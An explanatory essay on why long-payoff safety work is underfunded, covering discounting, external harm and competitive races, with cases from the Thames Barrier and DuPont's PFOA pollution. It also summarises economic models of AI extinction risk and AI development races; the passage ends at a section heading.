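# Short-term incentives and investment in technology safety work that pays off slowly

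## What slow-payoff safety work is and why it may be neglected

Slow-payoff safety work is research, testing or protection that someone pays for now to prevent harm years or decades later. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long suspected that companies and governments do too little of it. The usual explanation is "short-termism", a word that covers several problems that have little in common besides a delay.

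London's Thames Barrier is a clear example of safety work that pays off slowly. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed over 2,500 people in four countries and, according to IET's *As the Thames Barrier reaches 40 officials say it will need adaptations*, prompted the discussions that led to the barrier. It began work in 1982. Its designers had expected operators to close it about once every six years, and Designing Buildings' *Thames barrier* counts four closures by the end of the decade, so taxpayers in 1990 would have seen few results. By 17 November 2025 there had been 221 closures, based on figures in the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*. The flood plan for the whole estuary benefits 1.42 million people, according to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*.

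Long-term monitoring of a drug takes similarly long to pay off. A two-year clinical trial cannot detect a cancer that takes fifteen years to develop, so someone has to keep records on patients long after the drug goes on sale. Much of the benefit goes to later patients, whose doctors will prescribe a different drug.

Research on keeping future AI systems under human direction is a newer case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers train AI models towards mathematical targets that capture only part of what they want, and that nobody can yet reliably train the systems to behave as intended. Much of the work on this problem is meant to protect people from systems more capable than today's. Its benefits may come far sooner than a flood barrier's, perhaps within a few years, which weakens some explanations for neglect but not others.

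Other safety work pays off immediately. A carmaker that repairs a brake fault its customers can feel protects this year's sales. DuPont faced both immediate and delayed dangers from PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstructed the company's decisions from internal documents. After a study of birth defects, DuPont immediately moved women of child-bearing age out of the PFOA unit, and it set very low exposure limits for its workers. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had also entered the water supplies of nearby communities. The memo of their meeting that year contains no discussion of a safe limit for the neighbours. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for its reputation restrains a company when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but does little when harm is delayed, dispersed and only probable.

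### Discounting and present value

To compare a cost today with a benefit in twenty years, economists convert the later sum into its present value, meaning what it is worth today. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they mark the later benefit down. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Suppose the benefit is 300 and arrives in 20 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, its present value is about 202, because 202 growing at 2 percent a year becomes 300 in 20 years. At 7 percent, the present value is about 78. The gap is mostly due to the long wait. If the same benefit were only five years away, its present value at 7 percent would be about 214.

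People can have good reasons to discount future benefits even if they are not impatient. Money can earn a return elsewhere, and people in the future may be richer (official discount rates allow for this). *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) therefore distinguishes time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, from time preference, which is valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. In 1937 Paul Samuelson introduced the model that combines all these motives into one discount rate, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way. Later estimates of the rate varied widely, partly because different motives affect different choices, so a high measured rate is weak evidence of impatience.

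### Five causes of neglect

Most people who complain of short-termism have time preference in mind as the cause. The economist Arthur Pigou attributed this preference to a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. A person with this trait would underspend on safety even if they were certain to bear the whole later loss themselves.

Even a perfectly patient decision-maker may have a short decision horizon, the period beyond which they gain or lose nothing from the outcome. In 1981, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly saw no reason to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010" when discussing the funding of public pensions. Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* uses the remark to show how terms of office shape policy. Unelected officials have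 decision horizons too. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, Carney (2015), then governor of the Bank of England, put the horizon for monetary policy at two years and for financial stability at about a decade, both too short to include the worst effects of climate change.

External harm is damage that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. The legal scholar Roe (2022), in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that much of what critics call short-termism is actually external harm. He imagines a thousand firms that each gain $1 million at the expense of outsiders. One gets caught and pays $50 million. That firm looks short-sighted, but the expected penalty for each firm was only $50,000, so taking a longer view would not have changed any firm's decision. Roe extends the argument to people not yet born, who have no part in today's markets. On his account, a generation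 that leaves them a damaged climate is shifting a cost onto others, whether or not it is short-sighted.

DuPont shows how external harm and delay combine. The company could have built an incinerator to cut its emissions, which Shapira and Zingales estimate would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 present value. They estimate the health costs of going without it, for 70,000 people living near the plant, at $369 million. DuPont didn't build it. Between 1997 and 2017 the company paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and related commitments, but so late that their 1984 present value was only about $100 million. On those figures, the incinerator made financial sense only if the executives thought the chance of getting caught was above 19 percent. Nobody knows what odds they had in mind, though Shapira and Zingales doubt they were that high.

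Roe sees the case almost entirely as one of external harm, since a shareholder who held DuPont stock for all sixty years of the pollution still made money. Shapira and Zingales give the delay more weight, and the arithmetic partly supports them. If a bill of the same size had come due in 1984, DuPont would have needed less than a 2 percent chance of detection to justify building the incinerator. But the delay did harm by reducing the present value of DuPont's own bill. Even after discounting, the neighbours' losses were nearly twenty times the cost of preventing them, so a company that had to bear those losses itself would have built the incinerator.

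Safety work may also be neglected when there is a reward for finishing before rivals, because testing takes time. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer that holds back a model for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and governments may face the same trade-off if they believe other countries are not taking similar precautions. Researchers use mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety, called race models, to work out when rivals neglect safety.

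Even without a race, customers can have a similar effect if they reward something other than safety. Buyers notice price and convenience, but when choosing between two drugs or two AI systems, they can rarely see which maker spent more on guarding against a harm fifteen years away. AI developers often don't disclose the safety problems that came up while they built a product, so even customers who would gladly pay for safety have little information about which product is safer.

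### One programme, five decisions

If a safety programme costs 100 now and averts a loss of 300 in 20 years, whether it goes ahead depends on who decides.

| Decision-maker | Present value of the benefit they count | Cost they count | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, discounts at 2 percent | 202 | 100 | Yes |
| Bears the whole loss, discounts at 7 percent | 78 | 100 | No |
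| Firm that bears a fifth of the loss, discounts at 2 percent | 40 | 100 | No |
| Official who counts only the next ten years | 0 | 100 | No |
| Firm in a contest that bears the whole loss, discounts at 2 percent | 202 | 300 | No |

In the last row, the firm also loses a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 2,000 by doing the work, which adds 200 to the cost. If customers go elsewhere because the programme makes the product slower or more expensive, the lost profit also counts as a cost, and a loss of a little over 100 is enough to make the programme not worthwhile for the firm.

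A lower discount rate makes the programme worthwhile only in the second row, where any rate below about 5.6 percent is enough. The official counts no benefit at any rate, because the benefit arrives after the horizon ends. A stake that outlasts the job might help in that case, such as pay in shares that an executive must hold for many years, as might an agency whose responsibility does not end with an election. The firm that bears a fifth of the loss would count a benefit of only 60 even without discounting. Liability law, taxes or regulation would have to raise its share to about half before the programme pays.

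Even with a discount rate of zero, the firm in the contest would only break even, because its benefit and its cost would both be 300. A rule that binds all competitors could remove the extra 200 in cost, since no rival could then take the prize by skipping the work. Much of that 200 is not a cost to society, because a prize that one firm loses usually goes to another. Where customers are the obstacle, published test results or a trusted safety label might be enough.

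Several causes can also affect the same decision. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss and discounts at 7 percent values the benefit at about 16, and correcting only one of these problems would not change its choice.

Mistaking one cause for another can lead to the wrong remedy. Roe points to proposals to tax share trading or shield executives from shareholders, which supporters defend partly as ways to help the climate. If companies pollute because others bear the damage, these measures will barely change emissions and will draw political effort away from a carbon tax.

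### When low spending is justified

Safety work is neglected when spending on it is lower than would be worthwhile if the decision-maker counted everyone harmed, estimated the odds honestly and applied a defensible discount rate. Low spending is therefore not always neglect. The programme in the table is certain to avert the loss, but real programmes rarely are. At a 2 percent discount rate, it is worth its cost only if its chance of success is at least about one in two, so turning it down is not a sign of bias in someone who thinks the chance is one in three. The size of the loss matters as much as the odds. A 1 percent chance of averting a loss of 30,000 is worth as much, on average, as the certainty of averting a loss of 300, so a low chance of success does not by itself justify ignoring a very large harm.

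The 7 percent rate may be defensible as well. If 100 can earn 7 percent a year elsewhere, it grows to 387 in 20 years, more than enough to pay for a loss of 300. That reasoning holds for damaged buildings but not for deaths or other harms that money cannot put right.

Doubt seems to explain much of what looks like public impatience. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that Americans value policy benefits less when they come late, largely because they are unsure about the long term. John describes the study in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*. The 1,213 adults surveyed considered an imaginary reform of Social Security, the public pension scheme, that would impose taxes and benefit cuts for either 5 or 40 years to prevent much larger ones afterwards. Personal time preference was not a major influence on their answers, but they doubted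 that the reform would work and that later politicians would keep to it. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and telling some respondents that the reform would be "easy to carry out" reduced the effect of the delay. These survey answers about an invented policy may not predict votes, but they suggest that a government could win support for slow projects, without making people more patient, by making its promises harder to break.

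Uncertainty is a poor excuse for people who could have reduced it at little cost. In 1984, DuPont's executives were unsure how much harm PFOA did, but they knew it was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. Shapira and Zingales found that the executives chose not to study it further and doubled production.

### The kinds of evidence

How much each cause matters is an empirical question that no single kind of evidence settles. Formal models show how much a patient society ought to spend, or when rivals will cut corners, but the results depend on the numbers the modeller chooses. Laboratory researchers can vary one cause while holding the others constant, though only with small stakes and waits of minutes. Official discount rates show how much weight a government says it gives the future, but not whether it spends accordingly. Company accounts and election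 results reflect decisions with real money and votes, although several causes usually act together. Surveys and sales show what customers reward, which is not always what they say they want. The conduct of AI companies and governments since 2023 is the most direct evidence about AI, but it covers only a few years. Only historical cases cover the whole wait for a payoff, and the sea walls that people built are better documented than the ones they decided against.

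## Models of how much one society should spend on safety

Models of a society with a single decision-maker are useful for testing the role of impatience because they leave out external harm, rivals and customers. If spending little is still the best choice, the reason must be impatience, a short remaining life, or doubt about how large the danger is and how much spending would reduce it.

### A rule for safety spending

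Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this approach to the danger that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines an average person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. About ten years from now there is a one-time chance δ(x) that everyone dies, and more spending makes it smaller. The person chooses x to maximise

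u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the well-being from consumption now, and V is the value of life after the danger has passed. The discount factor β is the fraction of that later value that counts today. A factor of 0.99 a year means a discount rate of about 1 percent.

One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the well-being that the dollar would otherwise have bought. In return, the risk falls by −δ′(x), and each unit of that fall is worth βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

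u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c, and then multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) gives

x / c = [−δ′(x)x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c)c)]

The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The first bracket on the right is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The right side multiplies this effectiveness by the risk and by the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

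Jones fills in the right side with numbers that he considers low. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and an extinction risk of 1 percent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Safety spending relative to consumption should then be at least

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. In the baseline, Jones assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best choice is to spend nothing. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one later generation the same size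 as today's population raises baseline spending to 29.5 percent.

These percentages are too high because the calculation mixes two units of time. The 180 is in years of consumption, but the spending lasts ten years. At the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. After Jones's adjustments for ageing and discounting, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 years' income, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of what it costs. Measuring costs and benefits over the same ten years lowers the 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent. The baseline optimum falls to zero, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

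The rule still holds after the correction. It previously supported heavy spending under almost any assumptions, but the amount it supports now depends on how much safety each dollar buys.

### How much difference impatience makes

Jones's discount factor of 0.99 describes a patient person. A factor of 0.93, equal to a discount rate of about 7.5 percent, describes a fairly impatient one. If the value of later life stays the same, the change reduces Jones's lower bound by a little under half:

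1.8% × (0.93 / 0.99)^10 ≈ 1.0%

With consistent units, spending falls from 0.18 percent to 0.10 percent of GDP. In the United States, people who care only about themselves would still spend about $28 billion a year at the lower rate. Keeping the value of later life fixed is reasonable because the $10 million is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, so it already reflects how much they discount the years they would lose.

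Impatience matters much more when the danger is far away. At an annual discount factor of 0.93, a benefit ten years off counts for 48 percent of its value, and one fifty years off counts for less than 3 percent. At 0.99, the benefit in fifty years would still count for about 60 percent. A selfish forty-year-old would also have few years of life left to lose in fifty years. Selfish and impatient people would therefore pay something to avert a disaster in the next decade but almost nothing to avert one in fifty years, unless they also cared about future generations.

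Under the rule, the right amount to spend can be zero even when the danger is near. If remaining life is worth 120 years' income, spending 1 percent of one year's GDP is worthwhile only if it cuts everyone's risk of death by at least 1 in 12,000. For the more impatient person, the cut has to be at least 1 in 6,400. Such a cut may be impossible because the total risk is smaller than that, or because the danger, though likely, is too hard to reduce.

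### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Jones cites a similar argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, from the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. They start from the methods American agencies already use to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they concentrate on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. From published estimates of these dangers, they calculate that an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade.

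They then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it for ten years at 7 percent, a rate that American agencies have used, leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if later generations are not counted.

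This result holds at discount rates up to about 12 percent, but a modest error about effectiveness would overturn it. The package fails if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1. To support the 0.1 figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that all fit what we know about our own. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a conservative estimate and think 0.5 points is more realistic. They may well be right, but neither number is based on a record of past successes.

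The two arguments can be compared by how much each person's risk of death falls when a country spends 1 percent of one year's GDP.

| Assumption | Cut in each person's risk of death | Worth it at a factor of 0.99? | Worth it at a factor of 0.93? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 29,000 | No | No |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 1 in 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 1 in 500 | Yes | Yes |

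The comparison is rough because Jones considers only AI, while the package covers three dangers. Still, the assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of more than fifty, whereas replacing a patient person with an impatient one changes the threshold by a factor of about two. Impatience doesn't change the answer in any of the three rows, and would do so only if the true figure were between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 6,400.

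The package's average return could hide some measures that are well worth funding and others that are not, so a careful government would judge each one separately. The case for the package is also weaker in a smaller country, which would count fewer lives. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and its government puts a lower value on each life, so it could not justify the same $400 billion alone. It might justify a share of the cost if several countries paid together.

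Shulman and Thornley deliberately stop short of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In its strongest form, the argument is that so many people may live in the future that it would be an overwhelming loss if they never existed. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could then justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy.

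The two approaches differ on refuges, which are large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge might prevent extinction, but it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it saves few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, because the most effective measures are justified under both and additional spending achieves less and less.

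### Can awareness of danger make people less patient?

So far, impatience has been a fixed trait. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it depends on the danger itself. People who might not live to enjoy a later benefit have a reason to prefer an earlier one. If m is a person's own yearly risk of death and M is the yearly risk of human extinction, a selfish person with no other reason to discount has a yearly discount factor of

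(1 − M) × (1 − m)

If a person cares about their descendants as much as themselves and family size is constant, their own risk of death does not affect the discount factor, because children replace those who die. The discount factor is then 1 − M, where M is the risk of extinction, which would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, so a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it.

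The effect on impatience is small at the levels of risk that Jones considers. A 1 percent risk over a decade is about 0.1 percent a year, which lowers the present value of a benefit twenty years away by only 2 percent. If the risk were 1 percent every year, the reduction would be about 18 percent. But a larger risk also makes prevention more valuable. In Jones's rule, doubling the risk doubles spending relative to consumption, all else equal, which easily outweighs the effect of a slightly higher discount rate.

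Growiec and Prettner do not model the decision to spend on prevention, and they allow for an exception: if people believe that a measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and become more patient at the same time. The paradox is therefore more convincing for slow investments that are not meant to lower the risk. A city that expects the world to end has less reason to build a flood barrier, but more reason to pay for a measure that it believes will make that end less likely.

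Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction from AI, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. Accepting the risk becomes attractive only if well-being can keep rising without limit as people grow richer, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

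### When a large risk may be worth taking

The strongest objection to these results is that caution can also lead to deaths. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in order to use AI. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In Jones's middle case, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate from ordinary causes, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent.

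The jump occurs because extra income adds less and less to the well-being of people who are already comfortable, whereas extra years of life can directly make up for the years at risk. Without any health benefit, the limit is about 35 percent if the value of extra income falls slowly and 1.9 percent if it falls very quickly.

Discounting the future less can raise or lower the risk from AI that a society should accept. Jones considers a case in which AI makes consumption unlimited. If AI does nothing for health, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because longer lives for all later generations then count almost in full.

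In this model, society can only use AI or do without it. Jones points out that investing in safety might lower the risk, and that waiting until it does could be best. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk to gain another century of life should still pay to bring that risk down to 10 percent, and should pay more than someone who expects an ordinary lifespan, because survival is worth more to them. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model allows a pause in AI development, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause is best under some of its assumptions.

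Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the case for accepting risk furthest. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only people who are now alive and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

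(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing averages and should not be read as an acceptable level of risk. Few people would stake their lives on a 3 percent chance of survival, however many years they stood to gain. The same arithmetic would favour a technology certain to kill 96 percent of people if it gave the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom's later models allow for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, which lengthens the best delay in many cases. The analysis still leaves out future generations, and in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance. He also declines to draw a policy recommendation from the models alone.

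Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. In the model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year during the delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a safe launch is improving fast enough to make up for those deaths. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is about nine years.

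Impatience can give a person more reason to wait. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the eight months become 2.6 years, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries ahead, where discounting shrinks it, while the danger of dying in the launch is immediate. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the improvement to start soon. So when delay holds back a large benefit, knowing that a society is impatient is not enough to tell whether it will take too little care.

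These delays also depend on how quickly safety research works, which Bostrom assumes and does not measure. In his model without discounting, if any delay is worthwhile, the risk that remains at the best launch date is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and k is the speed of safety progress. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best plan is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If research reduces it by 50 percent a year, the best plan is to launch at about 3 percent. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the faster research also shortens the wait from nine years to four. On Bostrom's own assumptions, then, the people most eager for superintelligence have a strong reason to pay for safety research, provided the money speeds it up.

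## Models of rivals choosing between speed and safety

A developer with rivals has to consider what they will do while it runs its tests. Economists study such choices with game theory. They list what each player can do and what each stands to gain, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than an outcome they could have reached together.

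### The first race model

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

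Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the price are equal when

s = μ / (en)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Nobody here is impatient, because the model contains no delay at all. The teams cut safety only because they want to be the ones who win, and if e were 0 they would take every precaution.

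The formulas for other cases show that the risk of disaster depends heavily on what teams know. The table gives this risk when losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and skill can count for up to twice as much as safety (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win unless it takes risks with safety. When all teams can see each other's skill, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of the team behind it, so closer races are more dangerous.

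More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Splitting the same resources among more companies

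*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

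They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −400 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 on average, but letting a rival win is worth −120. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

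Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three developers.

### Separating impatience, external harm and the contest

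Neither of these models shows how much of the haste comes from each cause. Gan (2026) tries to separate the causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Reaching the end of the takeoff period early improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

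In the model, slowing down reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up month by month. One year's worth of knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. But a slower company also spends longer running risky systems at each stage, which adds danger. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add this exposure, and nobody would have a reason to do it.

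Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In the main case, the three companies at full speed finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so the cumulative hazard, H, is 1.39. If all three took one month longer, H would fall by 0.083, but the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 73 percent.

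Whether another month's delay is worthwhile depends on who decides. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, r the monthly discount rate and N the number of companies. The prize is a share π of the companies' total possible gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

| Who decides | Accepts another month if | In Gan's main case |
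|---|---|---|
| All companies together, under a common rule | V ≥ r | 0.25% |
| Each company alone, with no reward for arriving first | V ≥ Nr | 0.75% |
| Each company alone, in a contest | V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

Under a common rule, the only cost of waiting is delayed profit, which amounts to 0.25 percent a month at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A company acting alone bears the whole cost of its waiting but counts only a third of the safety it provides, since the rest protects its two rivals, so its threshold is three times as high. The contest adds another 7.5 points because waiting also gives the company's rivals a better chance of the prize.

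Removing the causes one at a time changes the outcome a great deal.

| Causes at work | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, external harm and contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and external harm | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

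If Gan removes the contest first, the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule shrinks by 63 points, so the contest accounts for 91 percent of it. If Gan removes external harm first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize.

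Impatience explains very little of this race. If companies weren't competing, they would have to discount the future at 2.75 percent a month, or 33 percent a year, to go as fast as they do in the first row. Even companies that impatient would spend only about 3 percent of their computing power on research if a common rule bound them all, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent instead of 75 percent.

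### How far to trust the shares

The contest's large share results partly from how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the contest's strength to produce that result. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest all the haste that discounting and external harm don't explain, even if companies actually hurry because they need revenue, fear a foreign competitor or love the work. Gan acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely determines the contest's part of the 8.3 percent.

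The shares also depend on the assumed danger. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan repeats the exercise at 25 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second and 44 percent on average, so external harm accounts for the larger part. At an assumed danger of 15 percent, removing the contest first closes only 35 percent of the gap. Below about 12 percent, discounting and external harm are enough to push companies past the assumed speed in the model, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, though the questions did not cover a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher. Someone who puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent has no reason to accept that the contest is the main problem.

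External harm includes more than the damage that companies do to each other's profits, which is all that Gan counts. The common rule is the pace that is best for the companies as a group, and it leaves out both the people a catastrophe would hurt and the customers who would benefit from getting better AI sooner. A company that had to pay for harm to the public would slow down more than one that counted only its rivals' losses.

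The results about remedies may be more useful than the shares. If one company slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one company, since rivals in their model slow down in response to a believable promise to go slowly. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and they speed up if it is small.

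Extra safety work can also speed up the race. If every company devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety, development would become safer at any given speed, so the companies would move faster. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies also followed a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

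A 69-month takeoff may be longer than any government would impose. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. Open publication works better in theory, because if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and companies would choose the pace a common rule would set without being told to. In practice, they release findings late and keep some secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

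### Waiting for someone else to go first

A company may prefer to let a rival take the risk of releasing a product first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can release a product now or test it privately and release it later. Tests miss some dangers, whereas a release reveals whether the product is safe. Because the two products use similar technology, each company learns something about its own product by watching what happens to the other's. But a company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product is safe.

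The outcome depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. When the danger is low, both companies may release earlier than would maximize their combined profit. When it is higher, they may release too little by the same standard, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. When it is high enough, neither releases early, and neither would if they cooperated. Waiting in the middle range costs the companies money but may help everyone else. If an accident would do great damage to society, it is usually best for both to hold back at first.

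When rival products are more similar, companies can learn more from each other, but they are also more likely to rush to release. This is because similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is most valuable when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe and compete for the same customers. Under some conditions, rushing and waiting are both equilibria, and companies rush only because each expects the other to.

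Choi and colleagues also work out how much a company should pay for an accident. Setting its profit from a safe product at 1, the right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the damage to society and C is the benefit to consumers. If consumers gain as much as the company earns, it should pay for half the damage, because it also collects only half the benefit. Such a rule deals with external harm but leaves the reward for going first untouched, so companies might still release too soon.

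The model fits products that a company can withdraw after a bad start, and it assumes that withdrawing them ends the damage. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake does not protect a company from a disaster that destroys both companies.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

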